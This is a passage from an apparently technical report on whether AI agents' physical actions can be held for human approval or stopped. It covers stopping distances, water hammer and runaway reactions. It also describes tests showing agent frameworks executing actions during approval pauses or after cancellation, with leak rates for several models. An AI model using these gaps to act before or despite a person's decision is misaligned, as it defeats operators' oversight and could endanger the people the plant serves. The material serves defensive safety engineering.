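The digital tests support the part of these designs that handles messages. The same software can hold a valve command or an email before it is sent, and an unsent valve command is just as harmless if waiting does no damage. Atomix adds only about 7 microseconds to each step, so speed is not an obstacle.

The tests are weaker evidence for how the runtime would handle delays and partly completed actions. Mohammadi and colleagues count a delay as safe. When they stopped the orchestrator from certifying earlier work as finished, Atomix blocked all 200 transactions and no conflicts occurred. At the waterworks, the same fault would leave the leak running while the deadlines for reversing earlier steps passed. An email in these tests is also either sent or not sent, whereas a valve can jam at 40 per cent, with the command sent but the action incomplete.

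Repeating a physical action also differs from repeating a software one. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) points out that a laboratory robot may be unable to reset its work, and that repeating a dose has different consequences from repeating an insertion. Atomix produced no duplicate effects in 200 simulated crashes, but those effects were entries in a database on the same computer. Any record of a dose would be on the doser itself, which may not keep one.

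Engineers could fill some of these gaps with the controller tests they already use for dry runs. The waterworks could connect the runtime to real valve and pump controllers and a simulated pipe network. It could then jam a valve during a commit, cut off the flow reading, and delay an abort until the pressure is too low to reopen the main safely.

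## Physical effects that cannot be staged

Every design described so far needs a state in which the machine can wait without doing harm. At the waterworks, a valve can stay open while its closing command is on hold, and a pump can return its water to the source. How many physical actions offer such a state is debatable.

A program can stage any command by holding it before sending it, but the leak, moving vehicle or chemical reaction that the command should control continues in the meantime. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that operate computers with agents that operate robots. It lists irreversibility and real-time coupling among five constraints that recur in physical work and leave less room to reverse errors.

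A waiting state is useful only if the machine can stay in it safely for as long as the check takes and then either continue or go back. Whether such a state exists depends on the physics of the effect.

### The physical commit point

A collision can become unavoidable before a robot touches anything. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle, whatever path it takes. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. Neither braking nor steering can prevent the collision.

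Viability theory extends this idea to harms other than collisions. *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation* (Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari, 2019) calls a state viable if some sequence of controls can keep the system within its constraints indefinitely. The constraints might require a legged robot to keep its balance as well as avoid obstacles. The set of viable states is the viability kernel. If avoiding collisions is the only constraint, the states outside the kernel are the inevitable collision states.

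The physical commit point is the last state from which some available control can still avoid the harm, so it lies on the edge of the viability kernel. A control is available if the plant has it in working order and can apply it in time. The physical commit point can come well before the effect, and sometimes before the agent has issued any command.

Bouguerra and colleagues find the kernel by elimination. Suppose a cart is approaching a wall at 4 metres per second. Each second, it can reduce its speed by 1 metre per second and then moves at the new speed, so braking as hard as possible takes it 3 metres, then 2, then 1. It may stop right up against the wall. Counting in whole metres, the algorithm works like this:

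1. Discard every state from which the cart must hit the wall in the next second. At 4 metres per second, these are distances of 0, 1 and 2 metres.
2. Discard every state from which the cart can only reach states discarded in step 1. This removes 3 and 4 metres.
3. Repeat. This removes 5 metres.
4. Stop when a round removes nothing more. At this speed, the cart is safe from 6 metres or more.

At 5 metres, the cart still has two full seconds of motion before it hits anything, and it is already too late to brake.

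A coarse grid of states can wrongly count some unsafe states as viable. Bouguerra and colleagues therefore check the path between one step and the next, so that any errors count viable states as unsafe instead. In seven simulated scenarios, a simple robot that followed the result never broke its constraints. Complicated machines require much more computation, and LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision. Engineers usually test only a few escape manoeuvres, such as braking, and treat a state as safe if one of them works.

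### Cuts and other all-or-nothing effects

Some effects have no useful halfway state. In the drilling example from Gray's Dr. Dobb's interview, stopping early would not help much, because a hole halfway through a plate is still damage. If a machine at the waterworks stops partway through cutting out the leaking section of pipe, the utility has a pipe that is neither whole nor ready for a new section.

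Most of the work before the cut can still be staged. The machine can clamp itself to the pipe, move the blade along the planned line without touching the metal, and wait while someone checks the line against the location of the leak. This catches a cut in the wrong place, which is probably the most expensive mistake, but not problems that appear only after the blade enters the metal, such as a pipe wall thinner than the drawings show.

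### Momentum and stopping distance

A moving vehicle carries on while a stop request travels and somebody considers it. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration, then:

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

A machine moving at 10 metres per second and decelerating at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to brake to a stop. A 0.5-second delay before braking increases the total stopping distance to 15 metres, and a 2-second delay increases it to 30. The extra 1.5 seconds of software, network or human reaction time therefore moves the physical commit point 15 metres further from the obstacle.

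Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the delay and quadruples the braking distance. LaValle notes that the region of inevitable collision therefore grows with the square of the speed. At very low speeds, the region is hardly larger than the obstacle.

### Water hammer

Moving water has momentum too. If a valve closes suddenly, the water behind it piles up and sends a pressure wave along the pipe, an effect known as water hammer. The standard formula, which Joukowsky published in 1898, is:

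pressure rise = density × wave speed × change in water speed

For water flowing at 1 metre per second in a pipe with a wave speed of 1,200 metres per second, this gives 1,000 × 1,200 × 1 = 1.2 million pascals, or 12 bar. That is three times the invented waterworks main's normal pressure of 4 bar, and it is added to that pressure.

A valve closure counts as sudden if it finishes before the pressure wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and reflected back. If the valve is still closing when the wave returns, the wave reduces the surge. *Transient Maths*, a University of Sheffield guide, puts the boundary at twice the pipe's length divided by the wave speed. In a 3-kilometre main with a wave speed of 1,200 metres per second, the return time is 2 × 3,000 / 1,200 = 5 seconds, so in theory any closure faster than 5 seconds produces the full pressure rise.

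In experiments, the boundary is less sharp than this. For *An Analysis of the Impact of Valve Closure Time on the Course*, Kodura (2016) closed a butterfly valve at different speeds on a steel pipe and a plastic pipe, measuring at least 35 surges in each. Joukowsky's formula was usable for closures shorter than a quarter of the return time. A common engineering formula for slower closures predicted far smaller surges than Kodura measured, and slowing the valve made a significant difference only when the closure took about ten times the return time. The pipes were only 32 and 35 millimetres wide, so the results may not apply exactly to a large main.

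The waterworks valve is just slow enough by Kodura's rule, since its 60 seconds of travel are 12 return times. This limits how far the designer can extend the hold by closing the valve faster. Closing it in 10 seconds would add 50 seconds to the hold and still shut the main after 90 seconds, but 10 seconds is only twice the return time, so the surge might be nearly as large as for a sudden closure.

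The pipe's material also matters. Kodura's figures imply a wave speed of about 370 metres per second in the plastic pipe. At that speed, the full surge in a 3-kilometre main would be only 0.37 MPa. But the return time would be about 16 seconds, and a valve would have to close over more than two and a half minutes to reduce the surge much.

During the surge, the pressure also falls downstream of the valve, and *Transient Maths* warns that this can draw contaminated water in through any opening. Closing a leaking main too quickly could therefore let in the dirty groundwater that the utility is trying to keep out.

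### Runaway reactions

Some processes get worse while a command waits. A leak worsens at a fairly steady rate, but a chemical reaction that gives off heat can accelerate, because the heat speeds up the reaction, which then produces more heat. Copelli, Derudi and colleagues write in *Chemical Reactors and Runaway Phenomena* that operators can lose control of the temperature whenever the reaction produces heat faster than the installed cooling can remove it.

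Pharmaceutical Online (1999) calls the point at which heat production overtakes heat loss the "temperature of no return". Heat production depends on the material and heat loss on the vessel, so the same mixture can be controllable in one reactor and not in another. The time of no return is the moment when a reactor whose cooling has failed reaches that temperature, after which it is too late to restore the cooling.

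An invented example shows how short the final stage is. A reactor is at 120°C when its cooling fails, and the mixture begins to warm by 1°C a minute. The reaction rate doubles with every 10°C rise. At full power, the cooling can offset warming of 4°C a minute.

| Time since the cooling failed | Temperature | Heating rate without cooling | Would full cooling stop the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 120°C | 1°C a minute | Yes |
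| 7.2 min | 130°C | 2°C a minute | Yes |
| 10.8 min | 140°C | 4°C a minute | Only just |
| 12.6 min | 150°C | 8°C a minute | No |
| 13.5 min | 160°C | 16°C a minute | No |

The time of no return is 10.8 minutes. A 30-second hold on the command to restore cooling makes little difference if the agent issues the command after 5 minutes, but causes the explosion if the agent issues it after 10.5 minutes. Any fixed hold on such a command is therefore hard to justify. Wang and colleagues require each held action to have a deadline, a condition that ends the wait and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. For a cooling command, the rule should be to release the command.

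Watching for a rapid temperature rise may not give enough warning. *Safe Curing Limits of Thick Composite Shells* models thick composite parts hardening in an oven, and distinguishes materials that overheat gradually from those that show little change for a long time and then heat up very quickly. Lithium-ion batteries also heat slowly at first. According to *A Review of Failure Modes and Safety Strategies of Lithium‐Ion Batteries*, laboratories usually define the start of self-heating as about 0.02°C a minute and full runaway as 10°C a minute. The first rate is just over 1°C an hour, which ordinary changes in a battery's temperature could easily hide.

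### Eighteen minutes in Louisville

A real accident shows how a plant can run out of controls one after another. On 12 November 2024, a reactor making caramel colouring exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two employees. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), the report of the US Chemical Safety Board, gives the sequence:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
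|---|---|
| 2:39 | The reactor's vent valve closes without a command |
| 2:40 | The control system orders the valve fully open, but it does not move |
| 2:47 | The mixture passes its target of 149°C, and the control system switches from steam heating to cooling water |
| 2:53 | A technician tries to open the vent valve with a wrench |
| 2:54 | The emergency relief system opens, and the pressure drops briefly |
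| 2:57 | The reactor bursts at more than three times its maximum working pressure |

The control system sent the correct command about a minute after the fault, with no delay for approval. The command failed because the valve was stuck, although its actuator was designed to fail open. With the vent closed, evaporating water could no longer carry heat away. The cooling water could not remove heat fast enough, and the emergency relief system would have needed to be four times larger to prevent the rupture. The physical commit point had probably passed by 2:47, ten minutes before the explosion.

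The commit point for the deaths came later than the one for the explosion. The plant's procedures required everyone to evacuate if the reactor exceeded its safe operating limits. For several minutes after the explosion became unavoidable, people could still have left the control room, but they stayed to look for the fault. CSB found that they had not been adequately trained on those limits and that no alarm alerted them when the reactor exceeded one. An agent that keeps trying to fix a process could delay evacuation in the same way, so it should send the evacuation alarm before it looks for a repair.

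A 2007 accident at T2 Laboratories in Florida developed faster. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, the operator had a colleague report a cooling problem to the owners at 1:23 p.m., and the reactor burst at 1:33. CSB (2009) concluded that an inadequate cooling system was the likely cause. Ten minutes is enough time for a conventional program to act, but not for a person to drive to the plant and investigate.

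### Control that is too fast to approve

A legged robot must correct its balance continually, even when it is standing still. Suppose it leans by 2 degrees and its weight is 1 metre above its feet. If the robot is rigid and nothing corrects it, the lean grows roughly as follows, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h the height of the weight:

lean after time t = initial lean × cosh(t√(g/h))

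The robot leans about 5 degrees after half a second and about 23 degrees after one second. If a person had to approve each correction and took the 33 seconds typical of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, the robot would hit the floor long before they approved the first one.

An agent does not normally issue these corrections, which makes them less of a problem for staging. Chen and colleagues' survey distinguishes a task step, such as a skill or a waypoint, from the control signals a lower-level controller uses to carry it out. An agent might order a robot to walk to valve 12, and a person can approve that order beforehand. But approving the walk also approves every movement the controller makes on the way, and nobody has seen those movements in advance.

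### Effects that must happen together

In the earlier example of two robot arms lifting a container of chemicals, gripping the container first provides a good waiting state, but the lift is harder to stage. If both arms rise at 0.2 metres per second and one starts half a second late, one side of the container will be 10 centimetres higher than the other. A container 1 metre wide would tilt by about 6 degrees.

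Giving both arms a common start time prevents tilt if their clocks agree, but they must also stop at the same time. If a stop request reaches one arm half a second before the other, it causes the same tilt. The controllers could agree on a stopping time slightly in the future, but that would delay every stop. A rigid frame connecting the arms is probably better, because it limits the tilt even when messages are late or lost.

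The waterworks has a milder version of this problem. To keep the district's pressure steady, the flow from the standby pump has to increase as the flow through the main valve decreases. Stopping only one of these changes halfway can do more harm than letting both finish.

### When stopping does the harm

Stopping a balancing robot on request is unsafe because the motors that move it also hold it up. Both permitted categories of emergency stop end with the power off, and cutting it immediately could drop the robot on the person who pressed the button. Real robots may fall even sooner than calculated above, because their knees can buckle.

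A controlled stop is a sensible default because it gives the robot time to crouch or sit before it loses power. However, it depends on the motors, the battery and the balancing software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop. The robot therefore needs a second safeguard for when it falls, such as keeping people further away than its height or supporting it from an overhead rail. Neither is practical for a robot that has to hand things to people.

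A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, and people depend on cooling pumps, ventilators and waterworks to keep running. The agent's operators need a safe alternative to stopping for each of these systems, and the agent's "stop" tool should trigger that alternative instead of cutting the power.

### Approving a range instead of each command

When commands are too fast or too numerous to approve one by one, a person can approve a range in advance and let the controller act freely within it. Viability theory gives this a mathematical form. Bouguerra and colleagues compute the viability kernel and then list, for each state, the controls that will keep the system inside it. They call this list the regulation map. An approved operating range is a simpler version of this map.

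The range should usually depend on the current state. For a vehicle with free distance d ahead of it, rearranging the stopping formula gives the highest safe speed:

v = a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of 2 seconds, the vehicle may travel at up to 10 metres per second when it has 30 metres free, 5.8 when it has 15, and 2.2 when it has 5. A person can approve this rule once, and a conventional program can apply it many times a second. If a person had to approve each braking command and took 33 seconds to do so, the speed limit with 15 metres free would be about 0.45 metres per second, much slower than walking.

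An approved range can be unsafe if the engineers who set it misunderstood the process. When CSB tested the Louisville ingredients, the most violent reaction began at 117°C, well below the normal target of 149°C. The approved temperatures were safe only while the vent could release heat and gas. The range should have specified a working vent as well as a temperature, and the plant did not record the valve's actual position.

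The company had received a warning in 2012, when tests on another product showed a similar rise in temperature and pressure. It enlarged the relief systems on the two reactors that made that product but did not test its other recipes. The reactor that later exploded had a smaller relief system when the company installed it.

Approving a range also gives the agent more room to make mistakes within it, like the one that brought forward the shutdown in the simulated acetone plant. A narrower range reduces this risk but means the agent must ask for approval more often.

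### Small amounts and low speeds

An agent can sometimes make an unstageable effect stageable by producing it a little at a time. This works especially well for reactions in which one ingredient can be added slowly. *Thermal Safety* (2020), a university lecture, gives a formula for the temperature that the mixture will reach if the cooling fails:

temperature reached = process temperature + unreacted share × maximum rise

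The maximum rise is how much the temperature would increase if all the ingredients reacted and no heat escaped. Suppose the process runs at 80°C and the maximum rise is 150°C. If the agent adds everything at once, a cooling failure at the start could take the mixture to 230°C. If it adds the ingredient slowly enough that only 10 per cent is unreacted at any time, and stops adding it when the cooling fails, the mixture will reach only 95°C. The feed valve is then an effective stop control. Closing a feed valve would not have helped in Louisville, because the sugar that decomposed was already in the reactor.

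At the waterworks, the agent could start the doser at a tenth of the ordered rate. If the agent has ordered 10 milligrams of chlorine per litre instead of 1, the water will contain 1 milligram per litre for the first few minutes. When the analyser reports that reading, the software can calculate what the full rate would produce and block the increase. But if the order was correct, the first water will contain only 0.1 milligrams per litre and may not be properly disinfected. The utility would have to discard that water or return it to the source.

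Reducing speed has similar advantages and drawbacks. At 5 metres per second instead of 10, the vehicle with a 2-second delay stops in 12.5 metres instead of 30. But closing a valve slowly prolongs the leak, and an aircraft cannot fly below its stalling speed. Even a partial cut is still a cut, so some effects cannot be made smaller at all.

### Keeping a tested way out

If a machine cannot wait where it is, it may still be able to escape. For example, a vehicle among fixed obstacles might brake, and an aircraft might circle. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses inevitable collision states to plan flights near mountains. A state is safe if the aircraft can fly at least one path from it that never hits the ground, such as a circle it can repeat.

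An aircraft flying at 20 metres per second and banking at 30 degrees turns in a circle about 141 metres across. If it follows a narrowing valley, it must turn back while the valley is still wider than that, even if the ground ahead looks clear. LaValle's more extreme example is a small aeroplane flying into a cave with a network of corridors, where the physical commit point may be the entrance or even earlier.

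An agent can apply the same rule to any plan, taking the next step only if a working escape will still exist at the end of it. One successful escape proves that a state is safe. If every tested escape fails, the state may still be safe, because an untested manoeuvre might have worked, so this method sometimes forbids harmless actions. Bouguerra and colleagues point out that if the escapes are poorly chosen, the method may forbid most states.

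The guarantee is weaker around moving people and vehicles. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* states that a robot that cannot see everything around it cannot in general rule out every collision. It instead uses passive motion safety, meaning that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. This is useful for a slow delivery robot in a corridor, but less so on a motorway, where a stationary vehicle is itself a hazard.

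The escape mechanism also needs testing under the conditions in which the machine will use it. In Louisville, the vent was supposed to fail open and the relief system to prevent a rupture. Either could have passed an ordinary inspection, but neither worked when it was needed.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Engineers can mostly determine by measurement whether an effect can be staged. For a given machine, they need to know how long the waiting state stays safe, how long the check takes, and whether the escape still works at the end of the wait. The waiting state must stay safe for longer than the check and the escape take together, even under the worst conditions the plant allows.

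| Effect | What to measure | Staging works if |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a vehicle | The full delay before braking, and the deceleration with a heavy load on a wet surface | The vehicle can stop within the distance its sensors have found clear |
| Closing a main | The wave's return time, and the pressure during test closures at several speeds | A closure slow enough to limit the surge still leaves time for the hold |
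| Running a reaction | Heat production at each temperature, and the cooling power in the actual reactor | The cooling can be restored before the time of no return, including any hold |
| Dosing chlorine | The time until the analyser detects an error, and the time until the water reaches a customer | A crew or valve can contain the affected water in between |
| Stopping a walking robot | The time it needs to crouch, with each likely fault present | It reaches the ground safely before it topples |
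| Cutting a pipe | The accuracy of the blade's position before contact | The errors that matter are visible before the blade touches the pipe |

A good safety record is a poor substitute for these measurements. The T2 explosion happened during the plant's 175th batch. Even 174 successful batches would not have ruled out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of 1.7 per cent per batch. The Louisville reactor had made the same product at least four times in the month before it exploded. A laboratory test on a small sample showed what would happen with the vent closed, which none of those batches had shown.

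The agent's own prediction is not a good substitute either. Of the 64 benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' survey, only 5 explicitly test whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions, and only 3 test whether it can verify the outcome. Little evidence exists so far on how well agents estimate a stopping distance or recognise a reaction close to runaway.

Engineers also need to repeat the measurements, because the physical commit point moves as equipment ages. Worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance, and deposits on a reactor's walls slow the removal of heat. In the invented reactor, if deposits halve the cooling power, the temperature of no return falls from 140°C to 130°C, and the time of no return falls from 10.8 minutes to 7.2.

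## Whether a stop request prevents the effect

An abort window of 30 seconds is useful only if a stop request sent within it keeps the valve from moving. Even if the operator sends the request in time, the valve may still close because the request reached one of the agent's tasks but not another, or because the command was already in a queue that the agent's software cannot clear.

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that supplies ready-made approval prompts, cancel functions and time limits. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks and found that in every one, an action could still take place after something should have stopped it.

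### Four rules for a stop

Khan wrote down what an operator would reasonably expect as four rules:

1. Approval: while the agent waits for a person's decision, no action that needs approval takes place.
2. Rejection: a rejected action never takes place.
3. Resumption: when the agent resumes after a pause, no action takes place twice.
4. Cancellation and time-outs: once the caller learns that a run has stopped, nothing more from that run takes effect.

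The frameworks' developers never formally promised these rules. Khan infers them from the functions' names and documentation, and describes the failures as a mismatch with what operators expect, not necessarily as bugs. An action counts as done once the tool can no longer revoke it, for example after handing over an email for delivery.

### Tests without a language model

Each test was a very small workflow with no language model, so the result depended only on the framework. The tools wrote to a log at the moment they took effect, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

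| Framework | Parallel action runs during a pause | Resumed work repeats | Cancelled tool still acts | Action lands after its time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
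| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | The action lands, and only then does the time-out appear |

The most serious failure occurs when an agent requests approval and issues a command in parallel. For example, the waterworks agent might ask the operator to approve its plan and, in the same step, order the main valve closed. The approval prompt pauses only its own branch, so the valve command goes out while the operator is still reading. Rejecting the plan has no effect, however quickly the operator responds, because the action finishes before the framework accepts any decision.

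LangGraph repeats work because it restarts a paused step from the beginning. If the step had added two litres of chlorine solution before asking for approval, it adds two more when it resumes. The frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

Cancellation failed mainly for tools running on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the main program cannot interrupt. The caller was notified of the cancellation, but the tool kept running and finished its job. In three of the Python frameworks, Khan also tried a version of the same tool that Python could interrupt. That version stopped cleanly, but an operator at the console cannot tell the two apart.

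The OpenAI framework has the most sensible approach to time limits. It does not allow a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt, so the engineer discovers the problem while writing the program instead of during a leak.

Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval prompt. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the prompt ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions placed after the prompt ran during the pause, nor did any of the 331 actions on parallel branches that were due in a later step. A workflow designer can therefore avoid the failure by putting the valve command after the approval. This is harder when the agent chooses which calls to make together.

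### How often agents trigger the failure

Khan tested whether real models do this by running four of them through LangGraph on three office tasks that had triggered the failure earlier. The sensitive action executed during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs in which the action leaked, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

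Whenever a model requested the sensitive action alongside another call, the action ran without approval. This was largely predictable from the earlier tests, because the workflow put the approval on one branch and the action on another. The frequency of such requests is more informative, and it varied greatly between models and tasks.

Ordinary work triggers the failure much less often. On tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Mohammadi and colleagues used for Atomix, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches of calls that included a change needing approval also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two or more changes into 9 of its 52 such batches, and Claude never did.

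The models' tendency to make changes one at a time offers little protection because the framework doesn't enforce it. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that required two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. A leak response that involves a valve, a pump and a doser is more like these tasks than like a customer-service call. Newer models may behave differently.

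### SoundGate

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every tool must ask for permission just before it acts. The request names the run, the particular action and whether it needs approval. SoundGate then applies its checks in a fixed order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
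4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

With SoundGate, the framework may still run a branch at the wrong moment, but the branch gets a hold or a refusal and has no effect on the world. When Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, none leaked. SoundGate also stopped every failure that the tests had found in the six frameworks. In 20 tau-bench conversations, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

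These results hold only if every effect passes through SoundGate. If a programmer forgets to connect one tool, that tool bypasses SoundGate. Khan's stronger version has the operating system block every network connection except the one to SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails visibly the first time somebody uses it.

SoundGate's rules suit emails and payments, but some need changing for machines. Cancelling a run blocks everything the run sends afterwards, including the command to reopen a valve it has just closed, so the waterworks would have to send recovery commands under a separate run. The duplicate check could also block a necessary retry. If the network loses the pump's start command after SoundGate has released it, SoundGate refuses the second attempt, and the pump stays off until somebody issues the command as a new action.

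Tools also do not act when they cannot reach SoundGate. This default is sensible for a payment, but during a leak the utility would need another way to close the main.

### Commands already in a device's queue

SoundGate cannot recall an action it has released. At the waterworks, the valve command passes through it within milliseconds and then waits in the controller for 30 seconds. If the operator cancels the run after 10 seconds, SoundGate refuses all new commands, but the valve still starts to move at 30 seconds.

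The stop button therefore also has to send a cancel message to the controller, and should report success only when the controller confirms that its queue is empty. Alternatively, the controller could request permission from SoundGate at the end of the hold, which would move the last check next to the machine.

A stop request can also get stuck in a queue. If a controller processes messages in order, takes 2 seconds over each, and has seven waiting, a new stop request waits 14 seconds before the controller begins to process it. Stop requests need a separate channel or priority over all other messages.

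If the link fails, no stop request can arrive. A common solution is to make a machine keep moving only while it receives regular permission messages. If the console sends one every 0.2 seconds and the motor stops after three are missed, the motor stops about 0.6 seconds after the link breaks. This suits a robot arm, but a pump supplying a district should keep running when its link fails, so engineers have to decide what each device should do when the messages stop.

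### Jobs that the agent has handed on

When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, a stop request may reach only the first. The public reports Khan collected include one of a cancellation that failed to reach the deepest active agent and one of a LlamaIndex job that ran to completion after it was cancelled. SoundGate helps only if the second agent's commands carry the same run number as the first agent's. If the waterworks agent's helper at the pumping station starts its own run, the helper can still act after the first run is cancelled.

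Khan also tested Temporal, a system for long-running jobs that records each completed step so it can resume after a crash. Temporal did not repeat any work, but it delivers a cancellation only when the job sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still running. A job that sent no heartbeats finished its action after the caller had learned of the cancellation. The time between heartbeats therefore adds to the delay before a stop request reaches the job.

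Robots can also keep moving after a stop request. *HODAgent* (2026) compares two agents guiding a visitor to the entrance of a reception hall. When the visitor told the robot to stop, an ordinary agent did not cancel the navigation job, so the robot kept walking. The HODAgent system cancelled the job, confirmed that the robot had stopped, and kept the entrance on its list as unfinished. This is a single recorded comparison, but the cause is the same one Khan found in software.

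Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, explain why this failure is common. Their agent looks for new events only between actions. In a simulation of their farm robot, if the battery ran low just after a drive began, the robot would keep moving away from its charging station until the drive ended. The prompt specified when to check, but the agent still checked irregularly.

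Lima and colleagues observe that most agent frameworks cannot force an arbitrary tool call to stop. They recommend either making robot skills cancellable or dividing long actions into short segments. The physical emergency stop on their indoor robot did not depend on either measure. A user pressed it when the arm was about to hit a table, and the agent learned of the stop afterwards and waited.

### Robot policies that send movements in batches

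Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces a batch of small movements. It produces batches because it is too slow to supply the motors with one movement at a time. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), one run of the model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the motors need a new target at least 50 times a second. A batch typically covers half a second to two seconds, and the model cannot react to anything that happens while the robot carries it out.

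If nothing can interrupt a sequence of 50 movements executed at 50 per second, the arm is committed to one second of motion. A stop request that arrives at a random moment during that second takes effect after half a second on average. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres in that time.

Recent papers report how long models take to compute a batch of movements and how much motion is waiting meanwhile. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports a computation time of 80 milliseconds per batch on a desktop graphics card. In *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026), the pi0.5 model took about 275 milliseconds, including network delay, and each batch of 48 movements covered 0.8 seconds. In *When to Switch* (2026), calls to the model took 271 to 372 milliseconds, and the robot still had 234 to 1,160 milliseconds of motion left when a new batch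 arrived.

These robots keep moving while the model prepares the next batch, so clearing the current batch is not enough to keep the arm stopped. A batch that the controller requested just before the stop could arrive a third of a second later and set the arm moving again. This problem resembles Khan's cancelled tool, and a similar remedy should work. The controller can number its requests and discard any batch requested before the stop.

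Shorter batches would also reduce the committed motion, but they can make the robot worse at its job. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, varied how many movements a robot carried out before looking again as it picked cubes from a conveyor belt. One version of the model did best with 5 movements and another with 15. The second version barely moved at the start of each batch, so with short batches it kept repeating that slow start. It is probably better to choose the batch length that suits the task and let a stop request discard the remaining movements. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) includes tests in which researchers change something mid-task and discard the queued movements.

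When a general-purpose language model controls a robot directly, a stop request must not wait for the model's next decision. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra operate a simulated robot. On ten simple tasks, the model averaged 16.7 decisions in 32.5 minutes, or about one every two minutes, and each decision produced about seven steps of motion.

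### How quickly robots and people stop

Stop requests that bypass the model are fast. Hübel, Lilja and colleagues (2026), in *BT-Agent*, put a language model on a four-legged robot and let a conventional onboard program interrupt it. In nine interventions, the program's speed command reached zero a median of 19 milliseconds after the program accepted the interruption. The model's next action came 3.2 to 3.9 seconds later. The 19 milliseconds do not include the time needed to notice the problem, send the request and let the legs settle.

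*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) measured more of the sequence on a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A detector on a laptop listens for the word "stop" and halts the arm without going through the language model. It worked in all 20 trials, and the median time from the end of the word to the arm's last movement was 210 milliseconds. With only 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

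The emergency stop in *VITA-E* (2025) worked in all 30 trials. *OpenZilo* (2026) reported some failures under a stricter measure, which required the robot to verifiably come to a standstill after the cue to stop. Spoken stops succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts and gestures with a sensor ring in 48.

People take far longer to say "stop" than the machines take to react. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 participants watched a robot and said "stop" when it made a mistake. Depending on the robot's display, they took an average of 4.7 to 5.5 seconds from the start of the wrong action for one mistake, and 14.6 to 15.8 seconds for another. VoiceGuard takes 0.2 seconds, so nearly all the delay comes from noticing the mistake and deciding to act.

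In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026), a button for correcting the robot raised its success rate from 55 to 86 per cent. Some users did not press the button even when the robot was failing, although they were watching closely and had nothing else to do. An operator monitoring a dozen pumping stations would probably miss more failures.

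### Stopping halfway

Even a stop request that works perfectly can do harm if it arrives between two commands that belong together. Suppose the waterworks agent orders the main valve closed at 0 seconds and the standby pump started at 20 seconds, and the controllers hold each command for 30 seconds. The stop button cancels held commands but cannot halt a moving valve, so pressing it between 30 and 50 seconds cancels the pump start while the valve continues to close.

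| When the stop takes effect | Main valve | Standby pump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 30 s | Stays open | Stays off | The leak continues, but the district has water |
| From 30 to 50 s | Closes | Stays off | The district loses its supply |
| After 50 s | Closes | Starts | The plan finishes as if nobody had pressed the button |

Pressing the stop button in the 20 seconds between the two commit points is worse than pressing it earlier or not at all. Issuing the commands closer together shortens this interval. Starting the pump first, as in the saga, removes most of the harm, because a stop during the interval then leaves the main open.

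Designers should therefore check whether the plant can stay at every point where a sequence could stop. Where it can't, the stop button has to do more than cancel the remaining steps. If the valve can reverse in mid-travel, reopening it takes as long as it has been closing, while the pump needs 30 seconds to reach a steady flow. So reopening the valve restores the supply sooner during the first 30 seconds of its travel, and starting the pump does after that. But if the operator pressed stop because the agent chose the wrong valve, only reopening it will help, however long that takes.

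Some agent software makes half-finished sequences more likely. *GhostShell* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that carries out each function call as soon as the language model has written it, while the model is still writing the rest. Its head, body and voice can also work in parallel. This makes a sociable robot more responsive. At the waterworks, such software could send the valve command before the model had written the pump command. A crash or a stop in between would leave the main closed and no command written for the pump. For linked commands, the software should wait for the complete list, as Atomix does before it commits.

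### What shortens the usable window

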